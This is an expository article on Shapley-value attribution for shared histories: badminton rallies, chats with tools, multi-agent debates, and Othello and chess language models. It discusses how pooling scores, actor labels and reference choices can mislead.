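# Attributing a model's predictions to the separate actors in a shared history

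## Shared histories and how a prediction is divided among its inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing it among the inputs. Each input receives a contribution score, a number for its share of the prediction. The standard methods suit a model that takes a flat list of facts, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts. For the many models whose input is a history that several parties wrote together, there is also the question of how much of the prediction is due to each party.

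In a badminton rally, for example, two players take turns hitting the shuttle, and a model can forecast later strokes from the opening ones. *ShuttleSHAP* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) examined two such models on 43,191 strokes from 75 professional singles matches. Each stroke is recorded as the player, the shot type (smash, lob, drop and so on) and where the shuttle went. The models receive the first two, four or eight strokes and predict the type and destination of later ones. Suppose player A lobs, player B smashes, and the model forecasts a defensive shot from A. A coach would like to know how much that forecast depends on B's aggression and how much on A's own style of play. Ranking individual strokes by importance only partly answers this question.

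In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) examine a conversation in which an airline's assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. They trace the promise to three parties: the customer, who gave a health reason; a lookup tool, which returned a record with an insurance field; and the assistant itself, which had earlier ruled that the customer was eligible.

The same problem arises in a team of software agents. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's replies and answer again. When a copy changes its answer, the cause may be either of the other copies' replies or its own earlier one. They also found that identical text had a substantially different influence on a copy when they attributed it to that copy instead of another agent.

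### Actors, turns and the order of play

In each of these cases the model's input is a shared history, an ordered sequence of turns, each produced by one actor. An actor is any distinct source of turns, such as a player, a speaker, a software agent, a tool that returns data, or the model itself, whose earlier output often becomes part of its input. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software library for explaining text generators, adds each newly generated word fragment to the inputs that share the credit for the next one. A chatbot's earlier sentences therefore share the credit for its next sentence with the user's.

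Chat systems usually attach a role to each turn. Tang and colleagues represent a conversation as a list of pairs, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and a text. The role often indicates the actor, but several actors can share one role. In the experiments of *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the interfaces had no separate roles for different end users, so the experimenters put everyone's messages in the user role and marked the speaker inside the text. Sorting those turns by role would merge people with different calendars and permissions into one actor.

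Histories also differ in who may move when. In a rally, the server hits the odd strokes and the opponent the even ones, so a stroke's position identifies who hit it. A chat with tools has no such regular order. The assistant may call a tool several times before the user writes again, so only a label shows whose turn an entry is. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, all three agents answer simultaneously in each round and see the others' answers only in the next. No agent can therefore have influenced another within a round, and a transcript that lists them as first, second and third adds an order that the events did not have.

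The remaining choice is the target, the quantity that the attribution divides. It may be the probability of a smash, an action that the model picks, or the error of a forecast. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often conflated them. The target determines what a score means. Wang and colleagues divide the forecasting error, so their scores measure how much an input improves the model's accuracy. An input that pushes a forecast strongly in the wrong direction has a large share in the prediction but makes it less accurate.

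### Dividing a prediction

To find what an input contributes, one needs to know what the model would have predicted without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the usual approach is to replace it with something uninformative, called the reference or baseline. The choice of reference can change every score. A coalition is a subset of the inputs that are kept while references replace the others. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the target that the model produces for that mixture.

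Take the rally again, with two strokes as inputs and the probability of a defensive shot from A as the target. Suppose the model gives these four values:

| Strokes left in place | Probability of a defensive shot |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| A's lob only | 0.30 |
| B's smash only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 |

An input's marginal contribution is the change in value when it joins a coalition, and it depends on which inputs are already in that coalition. For example, the smash adds 0.40 to an empty history and 0.50 when the lob is already there.

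Leave-one-out, the score that takes the least computation, uses only one of these figures. It removes a single input from the full history and records the change in the forecast, which is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for the smash and 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for the lob. The two scores add up to 0.70, but the forecast rose by only 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. The difference arises because the strokes reinforce each other, and leave-one-out counts the extra 0.10 from their combined effect twice, once for each stroke.

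The Shapley value removes the double counting by averaging over orders of arrival. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to assess what each participant in a joint enterprise is worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a participant's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a set N of n inputs, the score of input i is

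$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and both fractions equal one half. If the lob comes first, it adds 0.10 and the smash then adds 0.50. If the smash comes first, it adds 0.40 and the lob then adds 0.20. The lob's Shapley value is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, and the smash's is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. They sum to 0.60, the total to be divided.

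Efficiency means that the scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the full history and one made of references alone. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition. The null-player property gives a score of zero to an input that never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties. The null-player property does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues treat it as a consequence of them. A rule that splits the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it gives a share of the total to inputs that did nothing.

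The same paper gives an example that is relevant to histories in which one actor says far more than another. A parliament of 100 members passes bills by simple majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has two. Any two parties can pass a bill, but none can do so alone, so a party makes the difference exactly when it is the second to join. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders and therefore scores one third, despite the difference in seats. The number of turns an actor takes in a history is a similarly poor guide to its influence.

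Leave-one-out fails most plainly where inputs can replace each other. In Shapley's glove market, a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and two people each own a right glove, removing either right-glove owner doesn't change the total value, so leave-one-out gives both of them zero. The Shapley value gives each of them one sixth of a dollar and the left-glove owner two thirds. Conversations often contain similar redundancy. If a user states a travel date and the assistant repeats it, a model can get the date from either turn, so removing one of them may not change the answer.

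Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, found this weakness in time-series forecasting, where scores from changing one input at a time gave too little credit to inputs that others could replace. They ranked inputs by these scores and by Shapley scores, deleted them in order of rank on fresh data and measured how fast the forecast got worse. The Shapley rankings did better. The test replaced each deleted input with its average value, as their Shapley scores also did, so the advantage may differ for other kinds of deletion.

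Shapley's rule became a standard tool of machine learning largely through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who named their version SHAP. They considered explanations of a simple additive form, a base score plus one number for each input that is present. They then set three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output; an absent input must score zero; and if a model changes so that an input's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley value meets all three. For a linear model whose inputs are independent, the score of input j reduces to

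$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

which is its weight times its distance from the average. An input with an enormous weight scores zero when its value happens to be average, a reminder that the scores describe a departure from the reference and say little about an input's importance in general.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result holds only after someone has chosen the value function over coalitions, and that this choice has its own consequences. For a shared history, the choice includes what counts as an input. The mathematics works equally well with strokes or players as inputs and gives no reason to prefer either.

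### From single inputs to sequences

A history of n turns has 2ⁿ coalitions, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. But it perturbs only one set of inputs, which caused a problem for recurrent neural networks, because they read a sequence one event at a time and keep a summary of earlier events in a hidden state. Perturbing only the newest event leaves that summary unchanged, so the newest event gets all the credit.

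*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) solved this by perturbing the whole sequence. It treats the history as a grid with one row for each feature and one column for each event, and switches off parts of the grid by replacing their values with the average feature values in the training data. Switching rows on and off gives a score for each feature across the whole history. Switching columns gives a score for each event, and switching individual cells gives a score for one feature of one event.

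The method was tested on a bank's fraud detector, whose histories had a median length of 138.5 events. The distant past was pruned to make the calculation manageable. The pruning procedure splits the history in two just before the newest event and computes the Shapley values of the older and newer parts, which takes only four coalitions. It then moves the split back one event at a time until the older part's value falls below a chosen tolerance, and treats that part as a single input. A tolerance of 0.025 cut the median length to 14 and raised the share of histories short enough for exact calculation from 10% to 58%. The scores were still noisy. Over ten runs, pruning reduced their standard deviation from 1.71 times their mean to about the same size as the mean.

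On average the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score, and the preceding events, whose contribution the older methods had missed, accounted for the rest. In one history of 286 events, the latest transaction scored 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier scored 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, a sequence that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts.

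A stolen account has a shared history in which the owner produced the early events and the thief the late ones, and the analyst wants to know where the change happened. None of TimeSHAP's units corresponds to either person. A row covers one feature across the entire history, so removing it affects both people's events. In a rally, removing the row for shot type or player name would blank that feature for both players. A column belongs to one actor but covers only one of that actor's turns, and the scores of the actor's columns need not add up to the score the actor would receive as a single unit. A cell covers only one feature of one event. Pruning groups events by age, so it put the oldest 277 events in the history just described into one block. In a chat, such a block would mix the user's first instructions with the assistant's first replies.

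Work on other kinds of sequence has used similar units. *Play Fair* (2020) computes Shapley values for the frames of a video, treating each frame as a group of features that are added or removed together. It needs no reference values to stand in for missing frames, because its models accept sequences of any length and removing a frame just shortens the video. In eight-frame clips, an average of four frames lowered the score of the correct class, so a contribution can be negative. An attribution to actors also needs to add or remove a whole group of features together, but a frame is a moment in time, so its nearest equivalent in a conversation is a turn rather than an actor.

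The later methods that Zhao and colleagues survey divide time more coarsely or more finely. WindowSHAP scores blocks of neighbouring time steps, ShaTS scores a feature within a segment, and their own TempShap scores single cells for each step of the forecast. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) comes closest, since it scores groups of variables over stretches of time. According to *GRAIL* (2026), however, it forms those groups by testing for statistical dependence, so it could well put two players who react closely to each other in the same group. Wang and colleagues had made the general objection in 2023 that SHAP, TimeSHAP and a related method for trajectories treat the two sides of a rally as the same entity.

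### Reliance, effect and fault

Even with actors as the units, "how much did B contribute?" can mean three different things.

The question can be about reliance, meaning how far the model's output depends on B's turns in the history as it stands. Every method described so far addresses this question by changing some recorded turns, holding the others fixed, and running the model again, so the result describes the model. Wang and colleagues warn against confusing an input's relevance for a forecast with its causal impact. They add that a small score does not rule out a real influence, because the model may never have learned to use that input. If a model's predictions did not depend on B's turns at all, B would score zero, however hard B was smashing.

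A question about effect is about what would have happened if B had acted differently. A different smash would have drawn a different return, and every later stroke might have changed, so answering the question requires rerunning the interaction with B changed and all later turns produced afresh. Batra and colleagues did something close to this for a whole group. They ran the same agents on the same questions for the same number of rounds, both with and without access to one another's replies. Among the questions that had a reference answer and did not call for a number, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent when the agents could read each other's replies. An attribution on one finished transcript could not have supplied that figure, because it comes from comparing two sets of runs.

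Fault concerns which actor made a mistake and should answer for the result. *ASCon* (2026) reprints a prompt that instructs a language model to read the record of a failed team of agents and name the agent directly responsible and the step at which it first went wrong. The model must pick the most likely agent even if none made an obvious mistake. Judging fault requires a standard for what each agent should have done, which neither reliance nor effect provides. For example, a tool that returns a correct record has a large effect when another agent misreads the record, but the tool did nothing wrong. In the rally, the forecast may rely mostly on B's smash, and the smash may also force A's weak reply, but the error that lost A the point was a loose lob one stroke earlier.

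## How pooling the turns of different actors misattributes influence

A long history yields too many contribution scores to read one by one, so analysts summarise them, usually by averaging over turns, positions in the sequence or many games. Pooled attribution summarises the scores without regard to which actor produced each turn. In the examples below, every individual score is exactly right, but the summary is still misleading about who influenced the forecast.

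### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a model predicts how far a rally is tilting towards player A, and its forecast is a weighted sum of four strokes, two by each player:

$$f = 2a_1 - 2b_1 + 2a_2 - 2b_2$$

Each input is 1 when the stroke is in the history and 0 when the reference replaces it. The strokes do not interact, so each stroke adds its own weight to any coalition, and that weight is its Shapley value. The four scores are +2, −2, +2 and −2. Their mean is 0, which would suggest that the history has no influence on the forecast.

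If the players are instead the inputs, the coalition values are 0 with neither player, 4 with A alone, −4 with B alone and 0 with both. A adds 4 and B adds −4 in either order, so their scores are +4 and −4. Both sets of scores add up to zero, as efficiency requires. Zero is the correct net effect of the history, but it doesn't show that A and B have strong, opposite effects.

Averaging the absolute values gives 2 instead of zero, so the analyst learns that the strokes affect the forecast. But a model in which all four strokes raised the forecast by 2 would produce the same figure.

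Coarser units of time do no better. If an analyst scores blocks of two neighbouring strokes, each block contains one stroke by A and one by B and scores zero. TimeSHAP's pruning procedure would have the same problem. Its first split puts a₁, b₁ and a₂ in the older part, which scores 2. The next split leaves only a₁ and b₁ there, which together score zero. The procedure would therefore stop and treat them as a single unimportant input, although A's first stroke contributed as much as A's second.

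How much cancels depends on what is being forecast. Opponents tend to push a forecast of who will win in opposite directions, while defensive shots by either player may well push a forecast of rally length the same way. In that case the pooled mean is clearly above zero, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from each player.

### Position mistaken for actor

Analysts also average scores by lag, which is the number of turns from an input to the turn the model is predicting. The latest turn has lag 1 and the one before it has lag 2. Suppose that over many rallies the scores are high at lags 1, 3 and 5 and close to zero at lags 2 and 4. The model may be relying on every other stroke, regardless of who hit it, or it may be relying on the opponent's strokes.

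Rally data cannot separate these two readings, however many rallies we collect. The players alternate, so every odd lag is a stroke by the opponent and every even lag is a stroke by the player about to hit. Both readings therefore refer to the same strokes and fit any set of scores equally well.

They come apart only where someone passes or takes two turns in succession. The board game Othello has such cases. As Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, explain, a player who has no legal move loses the turn. In both of the following histories A is about to move, but in the second A had to pass just before the latest move:

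| History | Lag 5 | Lag 4 | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | B | A | B | A | B |
| A passed once | A | B | A | B | B |

If the model relies on odd lags, the high scores in the second history will again be at lags 1, 3 and 5, even though two of those moves are now A's own. If the model relies on the opponent's moves, the high scores will shift to lags 1, 2 and 4.

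Chats contain many such cases because their turns follow no regular order. An analyst who keeps only the conversations in which turns alternate discards the evidence that could answer the question.

### Fixed names and relative roles

Grouping turns by actor removes both problems if the groups match those the model uses. A group can have a fixed name, such as "Black" or "player A", or a role relative to whoever moves next, such as "mine" or "yours".

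Imagine a model that uses only the opponent's moves, which together contribute 4 to every forecast, and suppose that A moves next in half of the cases:

| Who moves next | A's moves | B's moves | Mover's own moves | Opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Averaging by fixed name makes the players look equal, which hides the effect. The averages should instead be taken by relative role, which gives 0 for the player who moves next and 4 for the other player and describes the model exactly. Averaging by name is even more misleading when the mix of cases is uneven. If A moves next in three quarters of the cases, A's average falls to 1 and B's rises to 3. B then looks three times as influential as A, only because of which cases the analyst collected.

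Wrong labels can also make contributions cancel out. If the mover's own moves contribute +4 and the opponent's −4, the average for each named player is zero.

Averaging by relative role can also hide effects. Suppose the model relies on B no matter who moves next, perhaps because it has learned B's style, which shapes both B's past and future strokes. B is the opponent in half of the cases and the mover in the other half, so both relative roles average 2. In either situation, the analyst should split the cases by who moves next before averaging. The pattern is visible in the first two rows of the table and is lost only in the third.

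### The labels inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can also look inside a model for the labels it uses. The most closely studied example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the mover's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The model receives only the list of squares played so far, such as "A4", and predicts a legal next move. The input doesn't identify the players or describe the board, so the model has to infer whose discs are where.

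At each of its eight layers, the model holds its intermediate results in a vector of 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those activations, here the contents of each square. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, so if it succeeds, the model already represents the information in a simple form.

The model's builders found that linear probes did badly at classifying squares as black, white or empty, while nonlinear ones did well. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead. On odd moves, when Black normally plays, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on even moves they did the reverse. They trained one linear probe per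 layer on 3.5 million games and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

The linear probe never exceeded 75.0% accuracy at any layer with the colour labels, but reached 99.6% with the relative labels. Always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each move gave 61.8%. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached 98.7%, so the activations contained the colours, but not in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

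The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m and s have the same sign. Suppose the activations hold both numbers. A linear probe for colour then needs a score

$$\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$$

that is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two ways for a disc to be black require α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0, which add up to γ > 0. The two ways for it to be white require α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0, which add up to γ < 0. No weights can satisfy both. Colour depends on the product of m and s, which a nonlinear probe can compute and a linear one cannot. The same thing happened in the table of averages: a quantity that is steady from the mover's point of view switches sides with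 every turn when an analyst labels it by fixed name.

The idea came from a single neuron in the sixth of the network's eight layers, which Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. It seemed to respond on odd moves when one particular square was white and its diagonal neighbour black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases the first disc was the opponent's and the second the mover's own. If the next square on the diagonal, on the far side of the opponent's disc, is empty, the mover can legally play there. Nanda then trained separate probes on odd and even moves. Each was close to perfect on its own moves and transferred fairly well to the other player's once he flipped its output, and the two were nearly negatives of each other. He notes that the rules give a good reason for this arrangement. If every disc changes colour,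 Black's legal moves become White's, so a model that represents discs as the mover's or the opponent's needs only one procedure for both players.

The probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. In each of 1,000 partial games, they chose a disc and pushed the activations in the probe's direction for the other owner, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves as errors. The edit reduced the errors per case from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by the same method reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The model's choice of moves therefore depends on the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

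"Mine" here refers to a disc's current owner, who may not be the player who placed it. A disc that Black placed on move 7 may have belonged to White since move 12. The experiments show that the model represents the current board in relative terms, but the board combines the effects of many turns by both players. The experiments do not measure how much Black's turns contributed to a forecast.

### Chess, and a case for fixed colours

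Random play could be a special case. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models with 8 and 16 layers on human games, to predict the next character in the written record of 16 million online chess games. Karvonen then trained one set of linear probes at White's moves and another at Black's. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller. Probes on untrained copies of the models got about 75%.

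These figures alone do not establish that the models use relative roles. When White is about to move, "mine" and "white" refer to the same pieces, so a model that stored fixed colours could do equally well on both sets of probes. Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), has a more informative comparison. A single linear probe for white and black pieces, trained across both players' moves, reached only 86%, while separate probes reached 98% to 99%. The shortfall is smaller than in Othello, perhaps because chess pieces never change colour and many stay near their starting squares. Karvonen guesses that the model learns one "program" for predicting a move from a board and reuses it for both players.

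Edits also worked in chess. Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move and removed it from the activations without changing the text of the game. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

All these probes looked for properties that a researcher had picked in advance. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without using labels. One feature in a chess model responded to a knight on f3, but only if it belonged to the player about to move. They selected this one example from a large number of features, so it shows that relative features can emerge without supervision but not how common they are.

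The chess models also held information about the players. Karvonen's probe distinguished low-rated from high-rated players 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. Adding a "high skill" direction to the larger model's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. A model can represent the pieces by relative role and also represent the players' skill, which doesn't change from turn to turn.

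A newer chess model gives another reason to be cautious about treating relative roles as universal. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on 94 million games and probed it with fixed labels, white and black, on data that included both players' turns. They then used those probes to delete pieces. The edits raised the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the altered board from 41% to 88.8%. Random changes of the same size left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the success depended on the direction of the edit and not just on its strength. Davis and colleagues did not set out to compare fixed and relative labels, but their result shows that fixed colours can be accurate enough to control a model's moves.

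The case for relative roles in board games also depends on a symmetry that many shared histories lack. In Othello, White's task is Black's task with the colours swapped. Users, assistants and tools have different tasks, so a model gains less from treating them interchangeably. With three or more actors, "yours" could also refer to more than one of them. In a debate among three copies of a language model, one copy may rely heavily on the first of its two peers and ignore the second, and a single label for "the others" would average the two peers' influence.

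### What disc placement already predicts

In the 2023 results, 75% accuracy for black and white looked like partial success, as if the linear probe had recovered some of the model's knowledge of the colours. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that it was not even that. A probe's score means little, Garg argues, without a floor, the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow. For Othello, the richest of the three floors used whether anyone had played on a square, which player had done so and how many moves ago. It left out the flips entirely, so it amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Garg trained classifiers on these facts alone and compared them with probes on Othello-GPT's activations:

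| Labels | Placement alone | Linear probe | Share of the remaining gap that the probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | None |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The remaining gap runs from the floor to 100%, which is attainable because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe for colour falls below the floor. Even a linear classifier given only the placement facts reaches 76%. So the linear readout of black and white adds nothing to knowing who put a disc where, and it misses the later effects of other turns on that disc. The relative readout captures nearly all of those effects. Garg's nonlinear probe for colour reached 89% and closed 45% of the gap, which again suggests that the information is present but not in linear form. Garg trained on far fewer positions than the earlier studies, so these probe scores are, if anything, too low. But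 a floor that included a rough guess about flips would be higher and leave less for any probe to add.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) again reached 99% accuracy with linear probes for the current player's and the opponent's discs, and asked whether those probes had anything in common. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that instead learns one vector for each square, one for each label and a rule for combining them. It matched the accuracy with 58% as many parameters. The labels needed only two dimensions. One separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. The model thus appears to reuse a single quantity across the whole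 board to distinguish "mine" from "yours".

The question of lag and actor also arises for the model's attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that nearly every head in the third and fourth layers of their version of Othello-GPT drew either only on the mover's own past moves or only on the opponent's. But their evidence is an alternating pattern over the move list, which a head that skips every other move would also produce. The relative labels of Nanda and colleagues have the same weakness, because they are based on odd and even moves, which match the players only until someone passes.

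Passes partly test whether Othello-GPT tracks the players only by counting turns. According to Garg, the input does not mark passes, and the model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a pass. A model that only counted turns would lose track of who was playing after a pass, so Othello-GPT must be using something more. Still, its error rate is more than twenty times as high after a pass as overall, and its high success rate may be partly due to easy positions. Passes are most common late in the game, when, as Nanda and colleagues point out, an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Checking whether the attention heads switch from odd to even lags after a pass would be decisive for them.

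Cao and colleagues studied the same issue through illegal moves. They classed a move as out of turn if it would have been legal for the other player, and treated this as a separate violation. Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations distinguished these moves from moves onto occupied squares and from moves that enclosed no discs. The activations therefore contain information about whose turn it is, beyond whether a move is legal. Cao and colleagues leave the question of whether the model uses that information to later work.

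### Reading a representation and showing its use

A successful linear probe shows that a property is available in a simple form at a given layer, but not that the model uses it. Nanda's post gives several other explanations for the probe's success. The probe may have computed the property itself from simpler features, although a linear probe has little capacity to do so. The property may be a by-product that the rest of the model does not use. Or the probe may have found something that only correlates with what the model uses. Garg's floors help with the first explanation by showing how much a classifier could get from the input alone, but they do not test whether the model uses the property.

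Hazineh and colleagues found information that a probe can read but the model does not use. Their linear probe recovered the board with 99.5% accuracy from the last two layers of the eight-layer model, but editing the model's representation of the board in those layers did not change its next move. The same edits worked in the middle layers, especially early in the game. Their explanation is that the model completes its picture of the board halfway through and has already used it before the last layers. In a one-layer model, a probe recovered the board with roughly 91% accuracy, about the same as from the first layer of the larger model. The one-layer model also played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing its board representation had no effect on its choices, so it must have been finding legal moves some other way.

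The larger model, too, may use more than one route. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in that half, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per case, so the board does influence late moves.

An edit that changes the output as predicted is much stronger evidence that the model uses the edited information than any accuracy score, but an edit can affect more than its target. When Karvonen deleted one pawn from a chess model's activations, the positions of the other pawns became less distinct. A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Othello-GPT changed its predictions only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers, and they suggest that later layers may otherwise restore what an earlier edit removed.

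The labels must be chosen first. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are the obvious categories to anyone looking at the board but are wrong for a linear probe of this model. Even the right labels do not give a contribution score for either player. Such a score would require comparing the model's forecast with the one it would have made without that player's moves, and an Othello record with all of Black's moves deleted is not a possible game.

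## What it means to remove an actor from a history

A contribution score compares a forecast made with an actor's turns to one made without them, and "without" can mean several things. Take the rally again, in which A lobs, B smashes, and the model then gives a defensive shot a probability of 0.80. Suppose it gives these probabilities when something else stands in place of the smash:

| In place of B's smash | Probability of a defensive shot | Contribution of the smash |
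|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the record ends with A's lob | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A passive stroke, such as a soft shot to mid-court | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B's most common stroke | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random strokes from other rallies, with the forecasts averaged | 0.45 | 0.35 |

All four contributions are correct, but each compares the smash with a different alternative. A coach needs a passive stroke as the reference to find out what B gained by attacking, and a typical or random stroke to find out what set this rally apart from others.

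### Missing turns and substitute turns

Removing an actor entirely works best when all the actors move at the same time. For example, a street scene is still realistic with one fewer pedestrian. In a turn-based game, players build on each other's moves, so deleting one player's turns can leave a record that breaks the rules.

An Othello game starts with White on D4 and E5 and Black on D5 and E4. If Black opens on D3, the white disc on D4 lies between two black ones and turns black. White can then reply on C3, because D4 now lies between C3 and White's disc on E5. Without Black's opening, D4 is still white, so the move to C3 encloses nothing and is illegal. Deleting the opening also changes who seems to be moving. Othello-GPT receives a list of squares without the players' names, so White's reply, now first in the list, appears where Black's move should be. Similarly, if a deletion leaves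 A's lob as the last stroke in the rally, the next stroke is B's, and the forecast no longer concerns A.

A common approach is to keep the actor's turn in the history but overwrite its contents with zeros or averages. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) point out in *You Mostly Walk Alone* that these values still carry a signal. In an image, a zero is a black pixel and an average is a greyish one. In a traffic scene with coordinates centred on one car, zeros would put a neighbouring car on top of it. If half of all neighbours pass on the left and half on the right, their average position is straight ahead. If a data set codes smash, drop and lob as 1, 2 and 3, averaging a smash and a lob gives the code for a drop.

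Random replacement avoids these nonexistent averages because it runs the model on real turns and averages the forecasts instead of the inputs. But the borrowed turns may not fit the rest of the history. For example, a stroke from another rally may start in a corner that the shuttle never reached. A passive substitute can fit better, but someone who knows the activity has to choose it. ShuttleSHAP uses a defensive stroke. In traffic, a stationary car may not be a passive substitute, because it can block the lane.

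### Conditional, marginal and fixed-reference Shapley values

These choices enter the Shapley value through v(S), the value of a coalition. Let x be the recorded inputs, S the inputs that stay in place, S̄ the rest, and f the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare three definitions. The conditional version fills the gaps with values that tend to occur together with the inputs that remain:

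$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the inputs that remain:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The fixed-reference version takes them from one chosen history x′:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) illustrates the fixed version with a model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are positive. If both are positive in the record and negative in the reference, each scores one half. If only one is negative in the reference, that input scores 1 and the other scores 0 because it stays positive. The scores therefore explain the difference between the model's output for the record and its output for one particular reference.

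The conditional and marginal versions differ when inputs depend on each other, as the turns of people who react to one another do. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example that translates easily to two players. Suppose each player either attacks (1) or defends (0), both options are equally common, and the two players always make the same choice. The model simply outputs A's choice and ignores B. In the record, both attack:

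| Turns left in place | Conditional | Marginal | Fixed reference (both defend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A's only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B's only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of B** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional version gives B half of the credit, although the model never uses B's turn. B's attack reveals that A attacked too, so knowing B's turn is as informative as knowing A's. This is consistent with the null-player property, which applies to the game v and not to the model f, because B changes the value of a coalition in the conditional game.

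Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. To measure an input's effect on the output, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise be. The statistician's notation for setting a variable by hand, due to Judea Pearl, is "do":

$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

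The right-hand side is the marginal version. Observing that B attacked gives us information about A, but entering an attack in B's slot does not change A's slot. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation was the right choice and that attempts to "improve" the approximation are a mistake.

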